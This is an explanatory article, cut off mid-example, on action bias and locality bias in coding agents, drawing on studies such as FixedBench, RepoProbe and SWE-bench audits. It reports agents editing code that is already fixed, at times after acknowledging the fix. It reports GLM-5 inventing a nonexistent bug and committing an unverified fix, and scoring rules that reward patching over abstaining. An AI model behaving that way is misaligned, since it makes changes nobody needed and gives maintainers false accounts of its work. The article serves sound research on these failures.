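# Locality bias and action bias in code-generating language models

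## What the two biases are and how a coding agent works

Action bias and locality bias are tendencies of language models that write and repair software. Action bias is a model's tendency to change code when it should investigate, ask, stop or do nothing. Locality bias is its tendency to change only the code nearest the symptom or already in view, when the right change is elsewhere or in several places.

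Researchers study both biases mainly in coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it submits a result. Software teams now hand routine maintenance to such agents. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which an agent receives a bug report, writes a change and submits it with no human review. Without that review, nobody can catch a needless or misplaced edit before it enters the product.

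### One bug report in the agent's loop

The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions and supplies the model's tools, instructions and limits. Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands are harnesses. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI about its own testing, describes a simple harness. The model takes one action, receives the output, and then takes the next. It has one tool for running commands and two for changing files. The harness also limits the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and a model that exceeds the limit must submit its work as it stands. The recorded sequence of actions and outputs is called the agent's trajectory.

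Suppose that a small shop runs on a Python program, and a user files the following issue, a written report of a bug or request:

> Creating an invoice crashes for customers who have no postcode. The error is "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'upper'", in invoice.py, line 88.

`None` is Python's value for something absent, and `upper` converts text to capital letters. An agent assigned this issue might proceed as follows.

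1. The agent reads `invoice.py` and finds that line 88 capitalizes the customer's postcode. It could edit at once, since a condition that skips missing postcodes would end the crash. It could also read on, because nothing so far explains why the postcode is `None`.
2. It searches the repository (the project's files together with the history of their changes) for the word "postcode". In `customers.py` it finds the code that loads each customer from the database and turns an empty postcode into `None`. It also finds that `labels.py` and `export.py` capitalize postcodes just as `invoice.py` does. Here a question to the user may be worth more than further reading: should the shop print an invoice without a postcode, or refuse to?
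3. It runs the program with a made-up customer who has no postcode. If the crash appears, the report still holds. If an invoice comes out, the agent could look through the change history for an earlier fix and then stop, with a message that nothing needs changing.
4. It edits one or more files. It could still ask first, particularly before changing code on which other files depend.
5. It runs the project's tests and tries the made-up customer again. It could investigate further by printing an address label as well, or undo the edit if the edit made no difference.
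6. It submits a change, an explanation without a change, or a question.

Localization is finding the files, functions or lines that a task concerns. This can include code that the agent won't edit. In *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025), for example, the search agent must also find code that holds key information about the issue. Reproduction is running code to see whether the reported bug occurs. The loop doesn't require an agent to do either before it edits, so an agent can change a line after reading one file and never run the program.

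### How the biases differ and combine

A patch is the set of line changes that an agent submits, and a hunk is one contiguous block of changed lines within it. Two patches for the invented issue, each with a single hunk, could look like this, with removed lines marked by a minus and added lines by a plus:

```
Patch A: invoice.py, line 88
-   code = customer.postcode.upper()
+   code = customer.postcode.upper() if customer.postcode else ""

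Patch B: customers.py, line 31
-   postcode = row["postcode"] or None
+   postcode = row["postcode"] or ""
```

Both patches stop the reported crash. Patch A leaves the address labels and the export broken, because those files still receive `None`. Patch B fixes all three files, since they all get the postcode from the same loader. An agent that submits patch A shows locality bias. If the shop had a reason to keep `None` in the loader, the right patch would need three hunks, one in each file that capitalizes postcodes, and patch A would contain only one of them. A small fix next to the symptom can still be reasonable, as patch A would be if `invoice.py` were the only file that used the postcode.

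Suppose instead that a colleague corrected `customers.py` yesterday and forgot to close the issue. The made-up customer now gets an invoice, and the right response is abstention, which means submitting no change to executable code. An agent with an action bias adds the condition to line 88 anyway. The program behaves as before, but the next programmer to read that line will conclude that postcodes can be missing and may write more code to match. An agent can also show action bias when the bug is real. If the shop's owner has to decide whether invoices without postcodes are acceptable, the agent should ask the owner instead of picking an answer and coding it.

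Action bias concerns whether and when to edit, while locality bias concerns where to edit and how widely. Each can occur alone. An agent could show only action bias by rewriting the postcode handling in all four files when the bug is already gone. Another could show only locality bias by spending an hour confirming the bug and reading every relevant file, then changing only line 88.

The two biases combine when an early edit ends the investigation too soon. The agent opens the file named in the error message, changes line 88, runs the invoice again, finds no crash and submits. It never reaches `customers.py`, and the successful rerun removes the most obvious reason to keep looking. A researcher can't tell from the finished patch alone which bias produced it. Patch A is too narrow if the loader is still wrong and unnecessary if someone has fixed it, so the researcher needs to know the state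 of the code and preferably have the trajectory too.

### Where the names come from

In May 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues applied the term "action bias" to coding agents in a study that gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, group it with "overediting" (rewriting more than a minimal repair needs) and "overeager" actions (going beyond what the user authorized). They argue that these behaviours share a mechanism, in which the agent starts, expands or continues an action after the available evidence has shown it to be unwarranted. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RepoProbe*, use "edit bias" for a narrower case, in which a model answers a question about a codebase by proposing code changes.

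Developers sometimes ask for action bias in their agents. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends starting instructions for harnesses that include the line "Bias to action: default to implementing with reasonable assumptions". OpenAI tuned those instructions on internal tests, and bias for action was one of the qualities it sought. Its *Prompt guidance* gives similar general advice but makes exceptions for cases such as a significant change in the task's scope or an irreversible step. The preference is understandable, since many users would rather correct a draft than answer questions. But the Codex instructions require every run to end in either a concrete edit or an explicit blocker with a question, and neither is appropriate when a colleague has already fixed the bug. Some of the action bias found in experiments may therefore come from the harness rather than the model's training.

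The same Codex instructions work against locality bias by calling for a fix to the root cause and not only the symptom. The term "locality bias" has no comparable origin. No paper on coding agents appears to use it in this sense, and it is best taken as a descriptive label for patterns that researchers measured under other names. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies "multi-hunk" bugs, which need coordinated edits in separate regions of the code. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), on crashes in an operating system's kernel, describes "amputation", in which the patch steers the program around the failing check and leaves the cause in place. In CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), an engineer tested agents on bug reports from Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines. Even agents that had found the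 right files often failed to connect the changes across them.

### How SWE-bench tasks work

Many experiments on both biases take their tasks from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its builders started with pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, the builders kept only accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed a test file. They then required at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

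For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024), OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. The remaining 500 form SWE-bench Verified. Each task has an issue, the repository as it stood before the fix, the human developers' own fix (the reference patch) and a set of tests that the agent does not see. Some of the tests fail until the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix and check that it hasn't broken the rest of the program.

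In Gloaguen and colleagues' notation, *R* is the repository before the fix, *X\** is the reference patch, *T\** is the set of hidden tests, *X̂* is the agent's patch, and *R* ∘ *X* is the repository after patch *X*. The agent resolves the task if and only if every test in *T\** passes on *R* ∘ *X̂*. The resolution rate is the share of tasks the agent resolves.

The builders selected tasks for which at least one test in *T\** fails on *R*, so an empty patch always scores zero. An agent that asks a good question and waits for a reply also scores zero, as does one that stops and explains why. A guess scores zero at worst and may score one. Because editing never scores lower than holding back, the rule doesn't penalize action bias, and a high resolution rate doesn't show whether an agent can tell when to leave code alone.

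The score also does not detect unnecessary edits inside a successful patch. Suppose an agent reproduces the reference patch and adds a further change *Y* that no test exercises. The tests pass on both *R* ∘ *X\** and *R* ∘ *X\** ∘ *Y*, so the agent gets the full score. *Y* lowers the score only if it breaks behaviour that a test covers. Applying the reference patch before the agent starts does not solve the problem, because the tests then pass for an empty patch and for any harmless but pointless one. Gloaguen and colleagues applied it in advance and had to add a separate measure of whether the agent changed any executable code, excluding comments, documentation and tests.

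Locality bias affects the score only when the tests cover the code that a patch leaves unfixed. A hidden test for the invented issue would probably create an invoice for a customer without a postcode, and both patches would pass it. Patch A would fail only if another test printed a label.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) contains a real case of this kind from the parse_crontab project. The code used names that exist only in the old Python 2. The human developer defined replacements once for the whole module. The agent, Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrote only the uses inside the one function that its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and for the next one. A later task asked for a small extension to how the program reads weekdays. The agent solved it when it started from the developer's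 code, but failed 8 of 10 tests when it started from its own earlier code, because the undefined names were still in a part of the module unrelated to the new task. The case was chosen as an illustration, so it shows that the tests can miss a narrow fix but not how often they do.

Human review catches more problems than automated tests do. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, which together supply 95 of its 500 tasks. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that had passed the automated tests. However, maintainers can reject a patch for many reasons, so a rejection is not by itself a sign of either bias.

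### The benchmark's present standing

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. The audit covered only hard cases, so that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks mean that at least about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, and its page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

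Contamination means that a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. To check what three models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt them over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact reference patch for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the file, the method and a code comment for another, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its patch from the task's identifier alone.

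These faults affect experiments on the two biases unequally. Localization results suffer most from contamination, since a model that remembers the reference patch can go to the right file without searching for it. Bug reports also make the search easier because, as Yang and colleagues point out, they often contain error logs and filenames that lead a model straight to the suspicious file. The invented issue, for example, mentions `invoice.py`. An agent that appears free of locality bias on these tasks may do worse on private code.

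Faulty tests can also produce the opposite error. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the issue describes one defect in a function, but the tests cover three that the original pull request repaired together. OpenAI's models often fixed the one defect correctly but still failed the tests. In a table of results, such a failure looks like too narrow a fix, although the agent fixed the defect as described.

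Experiments on action bias that apply the reference patch in advance are better protected from these faults, because the correct answer is no patch at all and counting changed lines of code does not depend on the hidden tests. A model that remembers the reference patch might still recognize it in the file and abstain for that reason, which would make its abstention rate higher than on unfamiliar code. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that their design avoids contamination completely. Comparisons between two sets of instructions, with the same model and tasks, are more reliable than the absolute rates, since most of these faults affect both sides.

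## Stale bug reports: editing code that is already correct

A bug report goes stale when someone fixes the bug but nobody closes the report. An agent working through a project's bug reports will eventually receive one. Gloaguen and colleagues studied this situation with FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks they drew at random from SWE-bench Verified. They committed the reference patch to each repository, then gave the agent the original issue, which describes the bug as if it were still present.

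### How FixedBench works

The benchmark has three kinds of task, which differ in the code's starting state. *R* is again the repository before the fix, and *X\** is the reference patch. *Xᴾ* is another model's failed attempt to fix the bug.

| Task | Code at the start | Hidden tests at the start | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | *R* | Fail | Fix the bug |
| Partial | *R* ∘ *Xᴾ* | Fail | Complete or correct the fix |
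| Resolved | *R* ∘ *X\** | Pass | Abstain |

The novel task is the ordinary SWE-bench task. To create the partial tasks, the researchers had GPT-5 nano, a small and comparatively weak model, attempt the issues, then discarded every attempt that passed the tests. They evaluated agents on 150 of these partial tasks. Most of the experiments concern the resolved task, which is the stale bug report.

The researchers also varied how easily an agent could discover that the bug was already fixed. In the easiest scenario, the project's history is available and its latest entry is the fix. The project's dependencies are installed, so the agent can run the program and its tests immediately. In the hardest scenario, the history is gone and the agent has to install the dependencies before it can run anything.

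An agent passes a resolved task if it changes no executable code, and fails if it changes even one line. It may still add a test for the old bug or a comment that the bug is gone. A harmless extra condition counts the same as a damaging rewrite, so the abstention rate measures how often agents leave the code unchanged, not how much harm their edits do.

### How often agents edited fixed code

Gloaguen and colleagues tested five models, each in its usual harness: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI, and Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code. They also ran GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar, an open-source harness. In the best scenario, with only the issue text as the prompt, the agents made unnecessary edits in 35 to 65% of tasks. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex did best, but none abstained in more than 67% of tasks.

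These rates depend on the tasks. ETH SRI, the researchers' group at ETH Zurich, describes an earlier run on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from AGENTbench, a set of issues from newer and less familiar projects. No model did significantly better than 50% in that run, and most models other than GLM-5 and the Claude models abstained in fewer than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.4 mini abstained in 24%, against 60.5% on FixedBench. The two runs may have differed in other ways too, but the gap is a reason not to treat 35 to 65% as a general rate for software maintenance.

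Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran a smaller test of the same kind. He applied each task's reference patch to 10 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick five times on each task, in a harness that offers little more than a command line. Each model submitted a change in 60 to 90% of its 50 runs. Only GPT-5 often submitted an empty patch, in 40% of its runs.

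Mehta's rule is stricter because he counts every non-empty patch as a false action, even one that only adds a test. On FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 added a test in 69.2% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone. If all those tests stayed in the submitted patches, Mehta's rule would cut Sonnet's abstentions from 130 to about 40 of the 200 tasks, or 20%. His higher false-action rates therefore don't show that his models were worse. The behaviour also appeared in his study's bare harness, so the vendors' own harnesses can't be its only cause.

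Two of the FixedBench researchers work at LogicStar, which sells automated software maintenance. LogicStar's *We Study Where Agents Fail. Then We Design Around It* (2026) presents the benchmark as part of the research behind a product that investigates every issue. Mehta, who works at the data company Snowflake, found the same pattern separately, which makes the basic result easier to trust.

### Four prompts compared

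The researchers wrote four versions of the prompt. "Issue" contains only the bug report. "Edit" adds a request to edit the codebase before the report. "Reproduce" adds an instruction to reproduce the issue first, then fix it and check the fix. "Abstain or fix" also starts with reproduction but continues: "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes." Otherwise, the agent is to fix the issue.

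To save money, they compared all four on only two models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The table gives the abstention rate on resolved tasks in the best scenario (higher is better) and the resolution rate on ordinary tasks with the bug still present. The 95% margins of error are between 4 and 7 points.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6: abstained on fixed code | Sonnet 4.6: resolved real bugs | GPT-5.4 mini: abstained on fixed code | GPT-5.4 mini: resolved real bugs |
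|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Edit | 56.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce | 65.5% | 71.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Abstain or fix | 80.5% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |

Asking the agent only to reproduce the bug did not help. Sonnet's rate rose by half a point (one task), while GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 13 points, a drop very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.000065 in a task-by-task comparison of the two prompts). In ETH SRI's earlier run, the same model's rate rose from 24% to 30%, so it is unclear whether asking for reproduction does harm. In both runs, GPT-5.4 mini did far better with the prompt that allows the agent to stop, reaching 88.5% on FixedBench and 77% in the earlier run. A plan that requires reproduction before the first edit may therefore also need instructions for what the agent should do when the bug doesn't appear.

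GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar improved in the same way, from 57.6% with the issue alone to 83.5% with the abstain-or-fix prompt. The prompt also helped in the worst scenario, where it raised abstention from 50.0% to 72.9% of tasks for Sonnet and from 52.5% to 85.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

The choice of prompt had no measurable effect on the agents' ability to fix real bugs, since the resolution rates under the four prompts lie within one another's margins of error. But GPT-5.4 mini's resolution rate was highest with the edit prompt, which also did the most damage to code that was already fixed. A team that watches only the resolution rate could easily pick that prompt.

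Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents improve when the prompt frames abstention as a successful outcome, which goes slightly beyond what their experiment shows. The reproduce prompt tells the agent to fix the issue whatever the reproduction shows, so an agent that follows it literally must change something. The abstain-or-fix prompt makes the fix conditional and forbids changes otherwise. The comparison therefore shows the effect of replacing an unconditional order with a conditional one. A fifth prompt that said only that making no changes is acceptable, without mentioning reproduction, would show the effect of permission alone.

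### Recognizing the fix and editing anyway

To see how the runs differed, the researchers read 50 of Sonnet's trajectories, defined ten kinds of behaviour, and had GPT-5.4 label the rest. They gave it the agent's commands and their output but left out the agent's reasoning text, which had led to wrong labels in a manual check. Compared with human labels, 80.5% of the behaviours GPT-5.4 reported were correct, and it identified 75.0% of those that humans had labelled. The percentages below are therefore approximate.

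When the prompt contained only the issue, Sonnet abstained in 130 of the 200 tasks and edited code in 70. The two groups of runs differed most in how much Sonnet checked before deciding.

| Behaviour | Runs that abstained | Runs that edited code |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the project's history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Reproduced the issue before any edit | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Acknowledged that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
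| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

In 87.1% of the runs that ended in an edit, Sonnet changed something other than what the issue described. In 47.1%, it made a change that had no effect on the program's behaviour, though GPT-5.4 applied this label more readily than the human readers did.

In one case from ETH SRI, GPT-5.4 mini was given an issue from Django, a framework for building websites. It immediately edited the code for the PostgreSQL database client, ran the relevant test only afterwards, and submitted the edit. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, the same model reproduced the issue first and left the repository unchanged. In another case, Sonnet 4.6 worked without that prompt on an issue from a project called opshin. It tried to reproduce the bug, looked through the history, found the fix and stopped. The AGENTbench issues include the version of the code in which the user saw the bug,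 but most agents never compared it with the current one.

While working on an issue from OpenAI's library for building agents, the Chinese model GLM-5 discovered that an earlier commit had already fixed the bug. It then claimed to find a nonexistent bug in unrelated code and committed a fix without checking whether the fix changed anything.

Calculating from the published percentages, Sonnet had already acknowledged the fix in 18 of the 70 runs where it needlessly edited code with the bare issue, or about a quarter. In the other 52, it never acknowledged that the bug was gone, so the larger problem was that the agent didn't find out about the fix. The labels may understate how often it recognised the fix, since GPT-5.4 missed some behaviours.

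The reproduce prompt raised the number of runs in which Sonnet acknowledged the fix from 136 to 159, but raised abstentions only from 130 to 131. In at least 28 runs, Sonnet acknowledged that the bug was gone and edited code anyway. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, Sonnet acknowledged the fix in 162 runs and abstained in 161. Sonnet acknowledged the fix about equally often under both prompts but abstained in 30 more runs under the second, which is the strongest evidence in the study that information alone does not stop the edits.

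### The cost on partly fixed code

An agent that never edits anything would score 100% on resolved tasks. The partial tasks test for this because their code looks repaired but still fails the tests, so abstaining is an error. The better prompt, abstain-or-fix, made this error more frequent. Sonnet left the broken code unedited in 70.7% of partial tasks when given only the issue and in 81.3% with the abstain-or-fix prompt. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. The margins of error overlap for Sonnet, so the increase is clear only for GPT-5.4 mini.

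Resolution rates were poor under both prompts. The change of prompt lowered Sonnet's rate from 8.7% to 6.0% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5.3% to 2.9%. Without somebody else's failed patch, the models had resolved 27.3% and 24.4% of the same tasks, so the patch lowered the rates far more than the change of prompt did.

When given only the issue, both models edited broken code less often than correct code. Sonnet changed executable code in 29.3% of the partial tasks and 35.0% of the resolved ones, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 22.7% and 39.5%. (The paper's text gives 23.7% for GPT-5.4 mini on partial tasks, but its table implies 22.7%.) The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different tasks, but it suggests that these agents did not base their decision to edit on whether the code needed a repair.

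A plausible reason is that a failed patch often handles the example in the report. The agent runs the example, sees it work, and concludes that the job is done, although the hidden tests cover further cases. In the shop's program, the invoice would print but the address label would still crash. Some SWE-bench tests, like those of the SymPy task, check behaviour that the issue never mentions. Such tests are probably more common among tasks selected because a weak model failed them, so part of the measured over-abstention may come from agents reading the report reasonably.

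*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers both errors in a single score. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of general office-type tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single changed detail that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. FixedBench could support a similar score, since the same issue can appear with its bug present, half repaired or gone.

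### One thousand reports under each prompt

Whether the abstain-or-fix prompt is worth using depends on the mix of reports a team receives. The table below uses the rates above to estimate results for a hypothetical 1,000 reports, of which 600 describe new bugs, 200 are stale and 200 concern partly fixed bugs. The researchers did not test the edit and reproduce prompts on partial tasks.

| Model and prompt | New bugs resolved (of 600) | Needless edits on stale reports (of 200) | Partly fixed bugs resolved (of 200) | Partly fixed bugs left alone (of 200) |
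|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, issue | 432 | 70 | 17 | 141 |
| Sonnet 4.6, edit | 420 | 87 | not tested | not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6, reproduce | 429 | 69 | not tested | not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 435 | 39 | 12 | 163 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, issue | 365 | 79 | 11 | 155 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, edit | 414 | 127 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reproduce | 405 | 105 | not tested | not tested |
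| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 393 | 23 | 6 | 187 |

The differences in the column for new bugs are within the margins of error, so they shouldn't determine which prompt to use. For Sonnet, switching from the bare issue to the abstain-or-fix prompt avoids 31 needless edits and loses about 5 repairs of partly fixed bugs. For GPT-5.4 mini, it avoids 56 needless edits and also loses about 5 repairs. The bare issue is the better choice only if a team considers a lost repair more than about six times as bad as a needless edit when using Sonnet, or about twelve times as bad when using GPT-5.4 mini.

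A different mix can reverse the result. With 50 stale reports and 350 partly fixed bugs, Sonnet would avoid about 8 needless edits but lose about 9 repairs. The real proportions are uncertain. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which duplicates made up up to 49% of bug reports, but a duplicate can describe a bug that nobody has fixed yet, so that figure is not an estimate of the share of stale reports.

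The lost repairs are also based on very few cases, since Sonnet's two rates correspond to 13 and 9 resolved tasks out of 150. The table doesn't include the harm done when an agent wrongly reports that a partly fixed bug is gone. Somebody may then close the report, leaving the rest of the bug in the program until another user runs into it.

### Training, reasoning or evidence

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the needless edits to training. Developers of coding models use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. Nearly all the coding tasks used for this require a change. If training scores patches as SWE-bench does, an empty patch never receives a reward. A model trained this way would learn to treat submitting a patch as success, and would keep submitting patches when there is nothing to repair.

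The researchers inferred this explanation from their prompts and trajectories, and did not train a model to test it. Their paper says only that the behaviour "likely stems" from training, but ETH SRI's account presents the explanation as fact. A proper test would train two copies of one model, include tasks for which an empty patch is the correct answer in the training data of only one, and compare the two on both resolved and partial tasks.

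Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text the model produces for itself before answering, had no significant effect on how often it abstained. With the issue alone as the prompt, its abstention rate was 61.5% at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. This result counts against the rival explanation that the agents think too little before they act, and the researchers concluded that more computation can't overcome the bias.

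The main experiment also ran GPT-5.4 mini at extra high effort with the same prompt, but the rate there was 60.5%, not 65.8%. This 5.3-point gap is larger than the whole 4.3-point rise from low to extra high effort, and the paper doesn't explain it. It could be chance variation between the two runs, since each rate has a margin of error of about 7 points. If 60.5% replaces 65.8%, the rate no longer rises steadily with effort.

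The significance test is weak as well. Four rates can fall into 24 orders, and only two of these, a steady rise and a steady fall, give a perfect correlation with effort. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2 in 24, or 0.083, which is the value the researchers report. No result could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. A small benefit from more reasoning remains possible, but for this one model the data rule out a benefit close to the 28 points that the abstain-or-fix prompt brought.

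The other rival explanation, that the models had too little evidence, has more support. Removing the history and the installed software lowered Sonnet's abstention rate from 65.0% to 50.0%, while adding a correct test for the fixed bug to the best scenario raised it to 72.7%. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was 52.5% in the worst scenario, 60.5% in the best, and 70.0% with the added test. Most of Sonnet's needless edits under the bare issue came in runs where it never acknowledged the fix, which is consistent with this explanation.

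Still, each model edited code in more than a quarter of tasks even when the evidence was within reach. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, Sonnet did as well in the worst scenario (72.9%) as it had with the bare issue, the full history and a ready-made test. GPT-5.4 mini did 15 points better. The agents could evidently find the evidence under bad conditions when the prompt gave them a use for it. With the bare issue, they tried to reproduce the bug much less often in the worst scenario.

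Lack of evidence therefore explains many of the individual edits, but not why the agents so often failed to look for evidence, or why Sonnet edited after acknowledging the fix. A learned tendency to equate success with producing a patch would explain both. It fits the partial tasks less well, because a model that simply equated the two should have edited the code in most of them, and both models made no edits in more than 70%.

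A broader tendency to accept a user's premises might explain the behaviour better. Gloaguen and colleagues compare it to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's beliefs, because the agent accepts the report's premise that a bug exists. In ETH SRI's run, abstention rates followed the models' scores on BullshitBench, a test of whether a model objects to nonsensical requests, rather than their coding ability. If that pattern holds, rewards for patches are at most part of the cause, and an agent's willingness to question any instruction matters too.

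### Results on newer models

The models tested on FixedBench date from early 2026 or before, and no published run appears to cover later ones. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on their paired tasks. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both halves correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. The ability to abstain was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so there is little reason to expect needless edits to disappear just because models get better at programming. However, these tasks were not code repairs, and the reasons to abstain included missing details and failing tools as well as false premises.

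The closest result on code comes from *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including two versions of GPT-5.6. When the reported bug was absent, the agents responded correctly in 10.7% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A response was correct only if the patch was empty and the final report pointed out the mismatch between the bug report and the code. This standard is stricter than FixedBench's, so the low figure doesn't mean that newer models have become worse, but it gives no sign that they have solved the problem.

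## Questions about a codebase answered with code changes

When a developer asks how a program works, the right response is usually an explanation, perhaps followed by a suggested change. Yang and colleagues built RepoProbe to test how well models give such explanations. The benchmark has 500 questions about 50 open-source projects, which average about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines of code.

### Where the questions come from

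The questions come from GitHub Discussions, a forum that a project can run alongside its list of issues. The researchers collected 5,233 answered threads from popular projects created since January 2024, hoping that few of them had entered the models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the 2,613 threads that were about the code and rewrote those that relied on outside links. Further automatic checks left 1,107. Human reviewers then removed more than half of these, mostly because the questions could be answered without understanding the project.

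Forum questions usually lack the filenames and error logs that make bug reports easy to trace, though some include error messages. A user of the invented shop's program might ask on a forum, "Can we sell to customers in countries that don't use postcodes?" To answer, an agent has to discover that `customers.py` turns an empty postcode into `None` and that three other files can't handle the result.

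### How an answer earns its points

The agent receives the question and the repository, and returns a written answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades that answer with a checklist it wrote earlier from the accepted forum reply. Each checklist has one to four factual items worth nine points in total, plus one point for clarity. Some items are all or nothing, while others allow partial credit. The grader must write its reasons before choosing one of the permitted scores.

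A checklist for the invented question might look like this. The last column shows the grades for an answer that warns of the crash in `invoice.py` and proposes the extra condition on line 88, but does not mention the loader.

| Checklist item | Permitted scores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that `customers.py` turns an empty postcode into `None` | 0, 2 or 4 | 0 |
| Names the three files that capitalize postcodes | 0, 1 or 3 | 1 |
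| Warns that creating an invoice will crash | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| Is clear and free of serious fabrication | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

The answer scores 40% because it omits facts. It loses no points for proposing an edit, so an answer that gave every fact and then recommended a pointless rewrite could still score 100%. The overall score therefore doesn't measure edit bias.

In a real case from a project called Pulse, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% on a checklist because it explained one solution in detail but missed a second. When the judge gave the same answer a general rating without a checklist, it received 50% in one run and 90% in another. Over five gradings of three models, the checklist scores had standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.4 points, compared with 2.9 to 3.5 for the general ratings. This shows that the judge is more consistent with a checklist, but not that the checklist is right.

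### Scores and kinds of failure

Yang and colleagues ran 20 models, all in Claude Code. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score at 62.7%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 62.1%, and Qwen3-Max had the lowest at 27.3%. GPT-5.2 earned 84.7% of the points for clarity but only 60.3% of those for facts, and it answered 26.0% of the questions perfectly. Its successor, GPT-5.4, scored 60.4% overall. Most of the models were running in another company's harness, so small differences in rank may partly reflect the harness.

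The researchers then used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort the answers that scored below 60% by type of failure. They published the results for three models.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation: finds the code but analyses it incorrectly | 29.2% | 43.0% | 26.0% |
| Shallow explanation: vague or incomplete details | 38.5% | 21.0% | 25.0% |
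| Context miss: doesn't retrieve the relevant files | 17.7% | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Edit bias: focuses on code edits over understanding | 10.4% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| Hallucination: refers to things that don't exist | 3.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

The table doesn't identify the version of Claude. It is probably Opus 4.5, which the researchers compared with the same two models when they tested the grading.

These percentages are shares of the low-scoring answers only. If a model scored below 60% on 200 of the 500 questions, an edit-bias share of 24.0% would mean 48 answers, or 9.6% of the total. The number of low-scoring answers isn't published, so readers can't do this calculation for the real models. Misinterpretation and shallow explanation were also more common than edit bias in all three models, though only narrowly in Gemini 3 Pro. Yang and colleagues' claim that the results confirm the "prevalence"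 of edit bias is therefore too strong.

The percentages may cover only a sample of about 100 answers per model, although Yang and colleagues write that the judge sorted every low-scoring answer. GPT-5.2's shares exactly match 10, 37, 28, 17 and 3 answers out of 96. The other two models' shares are all whole numbers, as they would be for samples of 100, though rounding could also explain this. Gemini 3 Pro must have had more than 100 low scores, because it gave 88 perfect answers but averaged only 51.3%. If only 100 of its answers had scored below 60%, its average would have been at least 55.0%, even if all 100 had scored zero. If the samples were about 100 answers each, chance could easily account for the difference between 10.4% and 13.0%, but probably not for the one between 10.4% and 24.0%.

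### The Windows symlink example

Yang and colleagues illustrate edit bias with a question about adk-python, a toolkit for building agents. A Windows user asked whether the project could add a setting for its log folder, because the program was crashing with a privilege error, WinError 1314, when it tried to create a symlink.

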